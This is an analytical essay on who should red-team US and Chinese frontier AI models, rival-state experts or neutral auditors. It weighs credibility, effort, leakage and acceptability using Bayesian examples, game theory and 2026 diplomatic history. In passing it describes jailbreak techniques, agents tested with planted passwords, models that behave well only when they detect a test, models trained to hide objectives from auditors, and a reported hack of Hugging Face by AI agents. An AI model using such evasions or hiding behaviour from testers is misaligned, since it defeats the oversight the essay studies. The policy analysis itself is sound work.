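# Rival-State Experts or Neutral Auditors: Who Should Attack-Test a State's AI Models?

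## Who would do the testing, and why does the choice matter?

Red-teaming, or adversarial testing, checks whether the safety claims about an AI model hold by deliberately trying to make the model fail or misbehave. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. AI companies red-team their own models before release, and some also invite government institutes or private organisations to test them. Most of this testing is between parties that broadly trust each other or can at least take each other to court.

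Suppose the United States and China, or any two powers that distrust each other, agree that outsiders must test their most capable models. Each could send its own experts to attack the other's models, they could bring in a neutral third party, or they could combine the two. The choice matters because a test is of little use unless the other government believes the result, and the testers it would believe are often the ones the tested state least wants near its models.

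### From a safety claim to a report

A test starts from a claim specific enough to attack. "The model will not give an untrained person useful help in making a pathogen more contagious" is much better than "Our model is safe", once both sides have agreed on what counts as useful help and how many failures, in how many attempts, would disprove the claim.

The developer then gives the testers some form of access, and the testers attack. They may ask for the forbidden content outright, present the request as fiction, split it into harmless-looking pieces, or switch to a language in which the model has had less safety training. They may also have another AI system write thousands of variants of a request and keep the ones that work. If the claim concerns an agent, a model that carries out long tasks with software tools, they can put it in a simulated workplace, leave a password it has no permission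 to use where it can find it, and see whether the agent uses it. Specialists grade the outputs, since a confident recipe for a pathogen may be nonsense.

In the last step, the testers report which claims they attacked, what access they had, how long they spent, and what broke. A clean report, meaning one that records no serious failure, is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even a thousand failed attacks do not prove a safety claim that one successful attack would refute. Its strength as evidence depends on how likely these particular testers were to find a flaw if there was one.

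Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's model has a serious flaw, and testers then report finding none. If the testers would catch such a flaw 90% of the time, their report should lower the government's estimate to about 9%. If they would catch it only 20% of the time, an identically worded report should lower the estimate only to about 44%.

Even good testers work with immature tools. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, reviews ways to verify AI agreements in its *Summary* (2026) and judges that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. It adds that the host could slip a weaker model into the test in place of the real one. Technical checks could catch the swap, but MIRI warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to support these checks against a well-resourced state.

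### What the tester can see

Under black-box access, testers can only send the model inputs and read its answers. Under white-box access, they can also inspect its weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves) and its internal workings as it produces an answer. Some arrangements fall in between, such as letting testers query a version of the model without its outer safety filters.

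The difference is clearest when a model refuses a request, because it is hard to tell from outside whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or has it but does not show it. Testers who hold the weights can briefly retrain the model until it stops refusing, then measure what it can do. They can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model most strongly towards a forbidden answer, while black-box testers have to guess. They can also examine the model's internal workings for signs that it behaves well only because it detects a test. A clean report from black-box testing therefore supports a narrower conclusion, roughly that these testers could not make the model misbehave through its ordinary interface.

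But white-box access comes close to handing the model over, because anyone who copies the file of weights has the model. Black-box access is safer for the host, but a rival can still train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on September 8 three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. China called the accusation groundless. A red team also sends a model large numbers of probing queries, so a host might struggle to tell testing from distillation. One proposed remedy is double-blind evaluation, in which the tester never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test prompts.

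The two powers also have unequal access to each other's models. Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download them, so American experts can already run full white-box tests on them without permission. The leading American models are mostly closed, and Chinese experts cannot test them this way. Washington would therefore concede much more than Beijing in a deal that covered only released models. Including unreleased models would reduce the imbalance somewhat, since both sides would have secrets to protect.

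### Two states and two kinds of tester

The host state is the one whose model is being tested. The relying state, usually the host's rival, must decide whether to believe the result. In a mutual agreement each country plays both roles, and a government may inconsistently demand access to its rival's models while refusing the same access to its own.

Rival-state experts are testers who work for the relying state or answer to it. They are the traditional choice in two-party arms control. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?*, a study of inspectors in past agreements, found that the parties checked each other in 58 of 61 two-party verification mechanisms. Earlier in 2026, the competing companies Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to do something similar by stress-testing each other's public models, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*.

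Rivals also examine each other's models uninvited. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how China's national vulnerability database announced what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude model, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists the episode among the signs of growing mistrust. The other side has little reason to accept a finding made without an agreed claim to test or an agreed procedure.

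It is also unclear who China's experts would be. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a guide to the talks from the American think tank Asia Society, lists eight Chinese ministries, agencies and military bodies with a stake in the matter, plus newer technical networks. It concludes that Beijing still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day.

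A neutral auditor comes from a third country, an international body or an independent organisation, and answers to neither state. But "neutral" can mean at least three things, and a tester may be neutral in one sense but not another.

An auditor can be neutral by nationality, funding or mandate. Nationality is the most visible of the three, and it matters because governments can put pressure on their own citizens and companies, legally or otherwise, and officials tend to assume that other governments do so. Neutrality by funding depends on who pays the auditor. Even one from a faraway country has a reason to keep the developer happy if it lives on the developer's fees. Neutrality by mandate depends on whose instructions the auditor follows, who can dismiss its staff, and who decides what it may publish. Auditors and developers already disagree about publication. An American charity that lives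 on donations might satisfy an American on all three counts, but an official in Beijing would probably reject it for being American.

Two hybrid options combine rivals and neutrals. A mixed team has members from the rival state, from neutral countries and sometimes from the host. In rival-designed, neutral-run testing, the rival writes the attacks, and a neutral carries them out and reports an agreed result.

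### Four ways to compare them

Effort is how hard the tester searches. Credibility is whether a distrustful government believes the result. Leakage is sensitive information, beyond the agreed result, that reaches the rival because of the test. Acceptability is how willing the host state is to admit a given tester and give it useful access.

No one kind of tester does best on all four criteria, because what helps on one can hurt on another. Rival experts have a strong motive to search hard, since a flaw they miss may later be used to hurt their own country. But their loyalty to that country also gives them reason to exaggerate what they find and to memorise whatever else they see. A neutral auditor has less use for the host's secrets, but it also has less reason to search hard, because it has less to lose if it misses a flaw.

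Acceptability can override everything else, because even the most diligent tester finds nothing in a model it cannot access. It can also affect how much access a tester gets. A host might give a neutral tester the model's weights but let a rival only query it, and the neutral could then find more despite being less motivated. The tester also has secrets at stake, because a good set of attacks on a model's knowledge of biological weapons reveals what the people who wrote it know about those weapons and what worries them most.

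### Where the United States and China stand

As of early December 2026 the two governments have a dialogue about AI and, it appears, no agreement to test each other's models.

CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report on whether China and the United States have reached a turning point on AI, traces their official talks to a first session in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. By Xiao's account, official talks lapsed for more than two years, although Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart them.

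Talks resumed on September 20, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. In July, some 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Lim and Kok write that calls for independent safety evaluations had grown more urgent since then.

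Days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match almost word for word, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. In both, the governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in November, but neither quoted passage mentions testing.

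Bessent raised testing in a speech in New York on November 10. The two countries expected to compare how they review advanced models before deployment and how they keep people responsible for oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bessent still described the incident channel as a plan, although a month earlier Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society had said in the CCTV News report that, as far as he knew, it was already running. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue carries no commitment to slow AI development. Comparing reviews is a real but modest step, because officials can describe their test methods without giving anyone access to a model.

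Trump and Xi met again the following week in Shenzhen. The AI result Bessent reported afterwards was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work in practice. On November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri was still proposing pre-release duties for developers as the next subject worth discussing, in the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

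Most published proposals stop well short of giving a rival state's experts access to a country's models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country does its own safety work and the two share limited information about emerging threats and ways of detecting dangerous capabilities. Xiao goes a little further, suggesting that the two sides converge on evaluation methods and expectations for pre-release testing, with a joint technical group that meets regularly and third countries as venues for experts. Dong, also from Tsinghua, suggests in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* using tests that third parties can repeat and cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights.

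*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers, published on November 24 by the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that promotes dialogue between the two groups. It starts with the problem of turning broad governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, which is also where a red team would have to start. It then discusses three approaches to checking those claims: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Red-teaming by visiting experts would fit best under oversight. The paper presents the approaches as complementary, which suggests a place for human testers alongside cryptography and hardware. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, more trials, and talks with public authorities and industry.

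### Who could be the neutral?

Singapore is an obvious candidate. It has close ties to both powers, and its AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University, has run joint tests of AI models with institutes from other countries, including tests in several languages and tests of agents. Those tests were cooperative exercises meant to improve shared methods. They took place within an international network of government institutes that included the United States but not China when it was founded in 2024. Beijing might reasonably question the institute's neutrality for that reason, regardless of its staff's nationalities.

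Private non-profit auditors have more experience of attacking frontier models. The best known is METR, in California. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. OpenAI did not let the testers retrain the model, and they did not see the final version, so even a friendly developer gave an auditor from its own country fairly narrow access. METR is independent of the US government but is still an American organisation subject to American law. If it tested a Chinese model, its hosts might well treat it as a rival state's team.

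United Nations bodies have the strongest claim to a mandate from both sides, but they have done the least testing and have mostly given advice so far. *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025), a brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisory board, sets out options such as audit trails that are hard to falsify, hardware that can provide evidence of what a developer has done, and protection for whistleblowers. It also states that developers' reports on their own systems cannot replace external oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument to the UN Security Council in September, calling for systems that let governments verify each other's commitments. That same week, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg,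 2026).

China has launched its own international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai. None of its 29 member countries is a major Western democracy. Xiao notes that some in Washington see it as China's answer to an American-led technology alliance, so a clean report from the organization on a Chinese model would probably change few American minds.

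## When is a test report believable to a government that distrusts the other side?

If the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization reported a serious failure in a Chinese model, American officials would probably believe it, because a body that Beijing launched has good reason to keep such a finding quiet. They would find a clean report on the same model most convincing if American experts had written it after months of trying to break the model.

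Whether a test report finds failures or none, it is generally most persuasive when the tester wanted the opposite result. The same tester can therefore be very believable when reporting one result and hardly believable when reporting the other.

### Who has to believe the report

The relying state can best trust a report from its own experts, because it can question them in private, read their notes and dismiss them if they mislead it. Its officials may still worry that the team exaggerates to please its superiors, but they have little reason to fear that it invents findings.

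The host mainly needs convincing of bad news, because it has to repair the model or hold it back. It will suspect the rival of inventing failures to slow the host's industry, but the host has the model and can try the attack itself.

Third states must decide whether to use the model, and perhaps whether to support one side's complaint against the other. They usually know little about the testers or the model, so they must guess at motives. They may also hear something different from what the relying state heard. Its government could receive a clean report from its experts in private and announce a failure in public, or learn of a real failure and say nothing.

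### Putting numbers on it

Testers can raise false alarms as well as miss flaws, so working out how much each report should move a reader takes three inputs. The prior, p, is the chance of a serious flaw before the test. The detection rate, d, is the chance that the tester reports a failure if the model has a flaw. The false-report rate, f, is the chance that the tester reports a failure if the model has none, whether through error or invention. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of a flaw after each report:

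- after a clean report: p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]
- after a reported failure: pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The inputs used here are illustrative. Nobody has measured these rates for states that test each other's AI models.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw (p = 0.30), and a third state watching a rival's experts test them thinks the experts would catch 80% of the flaws and wrongly report a failure in 20% of the sound models. By those estimates, the experts would report 240 real failures and 140 false ones, so a reported failure would be right about 63% of the time. They would also issue 620 clean reports, 60 of them on flawed models, so a model with a clean report would still have about a 10% chance of a serious flaw.

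Now suppose a neutral auditor catches only half of the flawed models but wrongly fails just 2% of the sound ones. About 91% of the models it failed would be flawed, but so would 18% of the models it passed.

| Tester, as a third state sees it | d | f | Chance of a flaw after a clean report | Chance of a flaw after a reported failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival-state experts | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10% | 63% |
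| Neutral auditor | 0.50 | 0.02 | 18% | 91% |
| Neutral auditor with a 30% chance of capture | 0.35 | 0.014 | 22% | 91% |
| Rival-state experts whose failures others can replay | 0.80 | 0.02 | 8% | 94% |

The third row allows for capture, where the host has won the auditor over. If there is a 30% chance of this, and a captured auditor always reports clean, a clean report leaves about a 22% chance of a flaw. A reported failure is as convincing as before, because only an auditor who was not captured would report one. Even if an honest auditor caught every flaw, a clean report would still leave about a 12% chance of one. How much a clean report reassures a distrustful government therefore depends heavily on how often hosts capture auditors in practice.

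Inventing failures has the opposite effect. If a rival's experts sometimes find nothing but announce a failure anyway, their reported failures become weaker evidence. Their clean reports become rarer, but each is as strong as before, provided that the experts invent failures equally often for flawed and sound models. So hostility alone does not make a clean report stronger. The rival's advantage in the table comes entirely from better detection and would disappear if hostile testers searched no harder than neutral ones.

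The last row assumes the rival must hand over each successful attack so that others can replay it. Inventing a failure becomes pointless, and f might fall to about 0.02. With d still at 0.8, a clean report leaves about an 8% chance of a flaw, and a reported failure is right about 94% of the time. The drop from 10% to 8% for clean reports depends on all the rival's detections being real. If some were invented failures that happened to be right, replay would eliminate those too, and the chance of a flaw after a clean report would stay near 10%.

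Roughly the same numbers apply to the relying state, which hardly needs a replay because it trusts its own experts not to invent anything. Other governments need one much more. If the host thought the rival would report failures in half of all sound models (f = 0.5), a reported failure that nobody could replay would raise its estimate only from 30% to 41%.

Replay has practical limits. The second tester needs the same version of the model, and the host may have altered it in the meantime. AI models also respond somewhat randomly, so confirming an attack that worked once in 50 attempts may take hundreds of attempts. If the failure is a usable recipe for a pathogen, few governments will want to circulate it. A replay also proves only that the model produced a certain output, not that the output counts as a failure.

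### Reports that nobody can check

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it has no direct consequences for the sender and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that when the sender knows more than the receiver and wants a somewhat different decision, the sender in effect reports only a range in which the truth lies. Under their assumptions, the message is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike.

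Suppose a flaw's severity runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and a tester always wants the government to react as if the flaw were 0.1 worse than it is. The government cannot trust exact figures, because the tester would inflate them. But it can trust a report limited to two words, "minor" for anything below 0.3 and "serious" for anything above. It reacts to each word with the average severity in that range, 0.15 or 0.65. A tester who finds a flaw of exactly 0.3 wants a reaction of 0.4, halfway between the two, so either word suits it equally. Testers who find milder flaws prefer to say "minor", and those who find worse ones prefer "serious". Once the tester's bias reaches 0.25, the government can learn nothing even from a two-word report.

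AI testers know more about their tests than the governments that read their reports. A government can check a reported failure if others can replay it, but it largely cannot check a clean report, one that found no failures. Testers can publish a log of every prompt they tried, but the log will not include the promising ideas they chose not to pursue. A government reading a clean report therefore has to judge the testers' motives and skill as well as their evidence.

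A known bias can help here. Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) showed that a rational decision maker may do better with a biased adviser than with a neutral one, even if the biased advice is no cheaper. Myers's *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998) applied the idea to foreign policy. When an adviser recommends something against their own leanings, the leader gets a warning that a neutral adviser could not give.

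A test is useful if its result could change a decision. In the worked example, suppose a third state will let its hospitals use the model only if the chance of a serious flaw is below 12%. A clean report from the neutral auditor still leaves an 18% chance, so the auditor's test is of no use to this state, but a clean report from the rival leaves 10%, which is low enough. Another state might support sanctions only if it were at least 80% sure of a flaw. A failure reported by the rival would make it only 63% sure, while one reported by the neutral auditor would make it 91% sure, which is enough to support sanctions.

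A distrustful government may be rational to want to send its own hawks, because a clean report from them is the most likely to change its mind. But it has to know roughly how biased they are, since it would learn nothing from the report if they would announce a failure whatever they found.

### Setting two interested parties against each other

Courts deal with biased informants by hearing both sides. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied when this works, assuming that the parties can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Sometimes hearing one interested party is enough. A host with excellent safety records will show them, and a host with good records will then show its own so that nobody mistakes it for a bad one. The same reasoning applies to hosts with progressively worse records, until withholding records looks like an admission that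 they are bad.

This only works if the audience knows what evidence to expect and draws the right conclusion when it is missing. A foreign government usually cannot tell which internal tests a developer has run, so it may not notice that one is missing. Milgrom and Roberts found that sufficiently opposed interests among the parties supplying the information can make up for such ignorance. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the condition as a requirement that someone wants the truth known, whatever it is.

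AI tests do not fully meet this condition. The rival usually wants a flaw exposed and the host wants a sound model recognised, but the host cannot prove that its model is sound, and the rival may sometimes want a flaw to stay hidden. An intelligence agency that finds a reliable way to take over the other country's AI agents might prefer to save it for a crisis. If the host does not know about the flaw, or does not want it known, nobody will disclose it.

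If a third state thinks the rival would keep one in four of the flaws it finds for its own use, the rival's effective detection rate drops from 0.8 to 0.6. Its clean report then leaves an 18% chance of a flaw, no better than the neutral's. The relying state presumably knows what its own agencies are withholding, so the report loses much less of its value to that state. This considerably weakens the case for rival experts when third states are the main audience.

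*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that opposed parties are also easier to motivate. If a single investigator looks for evidence on both sides and earns a bonus only when the findings change the decision, strong evidence for and against cancels out and earns no more than finding nothing. The investigator is therefore tempted to stop halfway or to hide evidence that weakens the case. Two advocates, each rewarded for winning one side of the argument, do not have this problem. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward the information itself as well as the decision, and again finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

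Only part of this carries over to AI. A rival's expert does have a case to win, and a successful attack is solid evidence for it. The host's advocates have less to search for. They can show that a supposed failure came from a faulty test setup, or that a safety filter would have stopped it in normal use, so they are more useful for checking the rival's accusations than for confirming its reports of no failures.

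Two biased experts can help even when nobody can verify anything they say. In Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001), a decision maker consults two experts in turn. Consulting both is never worthwhile if they are biased in the same direction, but always is if they are biased in opposite directions, and letting them rebut each other can then bring out the whole truth. By this logic, a close ally's opinion would add nothing to the host's, while a hearing at which the host answers the rival's findings could add a lot.

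*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares ways of consulting agents and singles out a similar procedure, in which agents with opposed interests speak publicly and in turn. This can give everyone the outcome they would have had with full information, and it can withstand collusion between the agents. Collusion is a concern for third states because two AI powers might agree to keep quiet about a weakness that both their models share. But the procedure requires everyone to speak in public, which is hardest to arrange for the most dangerous findings.

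*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that a decision maker may prefer two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. But in that theory, the decision maker has to delegate the task to one of the experts. A government that receives a test report still makes the decision itself, so Krishna and Morgan's theory seems to fit better.

Adding an adviser can also make another less honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) considers a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the loyal adviser to keep the informed one truthful and then, if the bias grows further, consult only the loyal one. In any AI test, the best-informed people are the developer's safety staff, who might speak openly to a neutral auditor but stop doing so once the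 rival's experts join the meeting.

### Does a go-between need to take sides?

Research on mediation raises a problem for neutral auditors in particular. Kydd (2003) argues in *Which Side Are You On?* that a mediator whose only stake in a dispute is avoiding war will often not be believed. In 1982, after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig had an envoy warn the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and Russian officials warned Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Milosevic accepted NATO's terms.

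Kydd explains the difference by asking what each mediator would have said if the threat had been empty. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he would have wanted Argentina to believe that Britain would fight whether or not it was true. A mediator who only wanted peace would have said the same, because a frightened Argentina was more likely to give way. Russia sided with Serbia and would have told Milosevic to hold out if NATO had been bluffing, so its advice to yield was evidence that the threat was real. A mediator can also be too biased to be informative, since one even more stubborn than Milosevic might have told him to hold out whether or not NATO was bluffing.

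A neutral auditor could easily be in the position of Kydd's peace-loving mediator. Suppose an international body believes that the testing agreement keeps two nuclear powers from a reckless race, and that reporting one failed test could wreck it. The body then has a reason to report that a model passed whatever it finds, even if the host has never paid or pressured it. To be believed, it must fear dangerous models enough to report them, without being so hostile to the agreement that it invents failures.

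Kydd's 2002 draft of *Which Side Are You On?* points out that NATO sought a mediator biased against itself, because only such a mediator could convince Serbia that NATO was serious. A host that is confident in its model might want the rival's experts to test it for the same reason, if it could protect its secrets.

The evidence from real mediations is mixed. Kydd cites a study in which conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones. *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias* (Beber, 2012) argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. It also argues that the mediators most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to take it on, which would make the historical cases a skewed sample. In *The Honest Broker* (2005), Kydd attributes a disagreement with other theorists largely to different definitions of "biased". Kydd's unbiased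 mediator does not care who wins, while a rival theory's neutral mediator prefers a compromise and so has a stake in the outcome.

The 2003 argument is about resolve, a state of mind that no outsider can inspect. The 2002 draft suggests that neutrals may do better when both sides are unsure about facts in the world, because an expert can then be useful to both. A flaw in an AI model is often this kind of fact. The developer may not know about it either, and a tester who finds it can usually demonstrate it.

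The draft adds that a neutral might stay honest to protect its reputation, if events later show whether it was right. In diplomacy they often don't, because when a concession avoids a war, nobody finds out whether the threat was real. A widely used AI model is easier to check, because users and hackers will keep attacking it after the audit and may expose a flaw the auditor passed over. Such checks work less well for a model that a government keeps secret or replaces after six months. *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, by Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, adds that mediators from democracies have more to lose by deceiving people, since their press is more likely to find out.

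Kydd later came much closer to recommending neutral mediators. *The Honest Broker* deals with mistrust, where each side would cooperate if it were sure the other would not exploit it. Mistrust describes AI testing better than a contest of resolve does. In a single encounter, a mediator is believable only if it would rather see no deal than see either side cheated. This rules out mediators who favour one side and those who only want a deal. Over repeated encounters, a reputation for honesty can make up for a limited bias, but unbiased mediators are still the best at building trust.

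A suitable neutral auditor would therefore be one that a flawed model from either country could harm. A small trading state whose ports and banks use both American and Chinese AI would be a better choice than an organisation whose budget depends on the agreement continuing.

A neutral auditor would also need to see the model for itself. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, prove that, under broad conditions, a mediator who knows only what the disputants choose to say achieves no more than they could by talking directly. This holds whether or not the mediator is biased, because anyone with a reason to lie to an opponent has the same reason to lie to a mediator whom the opponent will believe. Their analysis of disputes between 1937 and 1985 fits this result. They contrast such mediators with Robert Gates, the American envoy who visited India and Pakistan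 during their 1990 crisis and brought findings from US intelligence and war games.

An auditor who runs attacks on the model has independent information about it, but one who only reviews the developer's safety documents relays the developer's claims, however impartial the auditor is. Many real audits would fall somewhere in between, because the host decides which version of the model the auditor sees and which tools the auditor may use.

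## Do rival experts search harder and find more?

The worked example in which rival experts did well assumed that they would catch 80% of serious flaws and a neutral auditor only half. Hostility could produce a gap that wide if it makes testers search much harder, the extra searching turns up flaws, and the testers report them. But a rival's team might search hard and not report what it finds, or it might be eager to search but lack the access it needs.

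### How much harder do partisans look?

Defenders of the Anglo-American court system have long argued that partisans find more facts than neutral investigators do. *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) tested this on 104 first-year law students, who played attorneys in an invented criminal case. A man had been knocked down by a friend and had stabbed him with a piece of glass, and the only issue was whether this was self-defence.

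The students investigated by buying facts. They had five chances to buy as many as they liked, each extra fact cost more than the last, and they believed that the points they saved would partly determine their pay. Half of them were partisans, who earned more if their client won. The other half had instructions to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict did not affect their pay. The experimenters also controlled which way the facts leaned, so that a quarter, half or three quarters of what a student found was favourable. (Neutral students had no side, so for them "favourable" was only a label for the direction of the lean.)

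| Share of favourable facts | Average facts bought by partisans | Average facts bought by neutrals |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant. Partisans who were losing bought about 28% more facts than neutrals, while partisans who were level or winning bought no more than neutrals. Lind and colleagues suggest that neutrals stop buying facts once they feel sure what happened, while partisans stop once they have enough facts to win.

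A rival's red team wants to find failures, so it is losing whenever a model withstands the first attacks. If the students are any guide, the team would then keep searching after a neutral one had stopped. Clean reports are likely to come from these same cases, so the extra searching would make a rival's clean reports more reliable. If the model breaks early, however, the rival already has the failure it wanted and may not look for a worse one.

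But 28% more effort is far less than the worked example requires. Suppose each hour of searching has the same chance of exposing a flaw, and a neutral team's search exposes half of them. A team that searches k times as long then misses a share of 0.5^k, so searching 28% longer would catch 59% of the flaws. Catching 80% would take about 2.3 times as long as the neutral team's search. If both teams wrongly failed only 2% of sound models, searching 28% longer would lower the chance of a flaw after a clean report from 18% to 15%. The true gain would probably be smaller, since the flaws that survive a long search tend to be harder to find.

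The experiment may understate a rival's motive, because the students played for small sums, while a government that fears an attack through its rival's AI could assign a hundred people to the job. It may also overstate how much extra effort finds, because every purchase got a student a fact, while a red team can spend a week on an idea that leads nowhere. The groups were small, with 16 students on each side of the comparison in the top row.

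Economists who model the two systems have not settled the question. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare a court that weighs the most favourable piece of evidence from each party with a neutral investigator who averages a sample. They find that neither always does better. Shin, in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. In both models, two parties produce evidence, whereas in an AI test the attacker produces most of it.

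The contrast between extremes and averages does apply to testing AI models. A single successful attack can refute a safety claim, so the tester should look for the most damaging output, not the typical one. Partisans are inclined to do this already. A neutral auditor can also do it if it is hired and paid to find the worst case, which would let the state get some of the benefit of a hostile tester without using one.

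### Access, skill and knowing where to look

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI systems after something has gone wrong, argues that what an investigator can establish depends first on their level of access. It describes grey-box access, which falls between white-box and black-box, as access to usage logs, the operator's standing instructions to the model and records of what its agents did, but not to the weights. A tester with such logs might discover that someone has already hijacked a deployed agent, which new attacks would not reveal.

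A tester's access to a model usually depends on how close the tester is to the developer. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a developer's own staff may see everything, while outside researchers can often only query the finished product. A rival state's experts are about as far from the developer as a tester can be.

Auditing games can show how much better access helps a tester. Researchers train a model to have a secret objective or habit, and investigators who do not know the secret try to uncover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave teams different access to a model and had them look for its hidden objective. *AuditBench* (2026) uses an AI agent as the investigator and varies the agent's tools. The target models have hidden behaviours and were further trained not to admit to them.

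White-box tools, which read a model's internal activity, raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of target models and made almost no difference on another. The agent did best with black-box tools that gave its questioning more structure.

This evidence comes from an AI agent using current tools, and expert humans with the weights might do considerably better. They could also use the weights to retrain the model, not just to read its internal activity. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a neutral with the weights will outperform a rival without them. A rival with skilled people, good black-box tools and enough time could do very well without access to the weights.

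*AuditBench* also shows that a tester's results depend heavily on what the tester thinks to look for. One of its tools, an automated tester called Petri, performed below its potential because its default instructions covered a fairly narrow set of scenarios, mostly about high-stakes sabotage. Some hidden behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appeared in ordinary answers, where an investigator could see them without being especially hostile.

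The main contribution of a rival's experts might be different suspicions rather than extra hours. Chinese testers of an American model might check how it treats requests in Chinese dialects, or whether its agents behave differently on a Chinese company's network. A Californian auditor might never think of either. This advantage comes from knowledge and background, so a neutral auditor could gain part of it by hiring widely or by asking the rival for a list of its worries.

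### What partisans leave out

The law students also had to choose which facts to pass on to the judge. Neutrals passed on almost exactly the mix they had found, while partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. The partisan groups averaged between 0.81 and 0.97 on Lind and colleagues' index, where 0 means a faithful selection and 1 means the most slanted one possible.

As a result, the judge did not receive more facts even though losing partisans searched harder. Two opposing partisans together gave the judge 18 or 19 different facts on average, and two neutrals gave about 20, a difference that could be due to chance. But the partisans made lopsided evidence look more even. When the facts ran 75 to 25 against one side, the judge heard a case that ran about 64 to 36. This protects a party against an unlucky first batch of evidence, but it also makes a strong case look weaker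 than it is. When a partisan faced a neutral, the judge heard an evenly balanced case as 60 to 40 in the partisan's favour.

Failed attacks weaken the case a rival's red team is trying to make. Obtaining a recipe three times in 50,000 attempts is weaker evidence against a model than obtaining it three times in five, so a partisan has a strong reason to leave out the number of attempts. An agreement could require testers to report that number, but honest misjudgement would be harder to correct. Lind and colleagues noticed that students acting as partisans passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own client when they faced other partisans. The researchers suspected that these students were keener to win and so mistook bad facts for good ones. A keen tester might likewise sincerely count a vague, useless answer about pathogens as dangerous.

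### Flaws worth keeping

A rival can make a model look worse than it is by leaving out failed attacks, or better than it is by keeping a flaw secret for its own use. If the rival reported the flaw, the host would repair it and the rival could no longer exploit it. Governments have faced this choice between reporting and exploiting flaws in ordinary software for decades. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could exploit it. The attack code then leaked, and in 2017 the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

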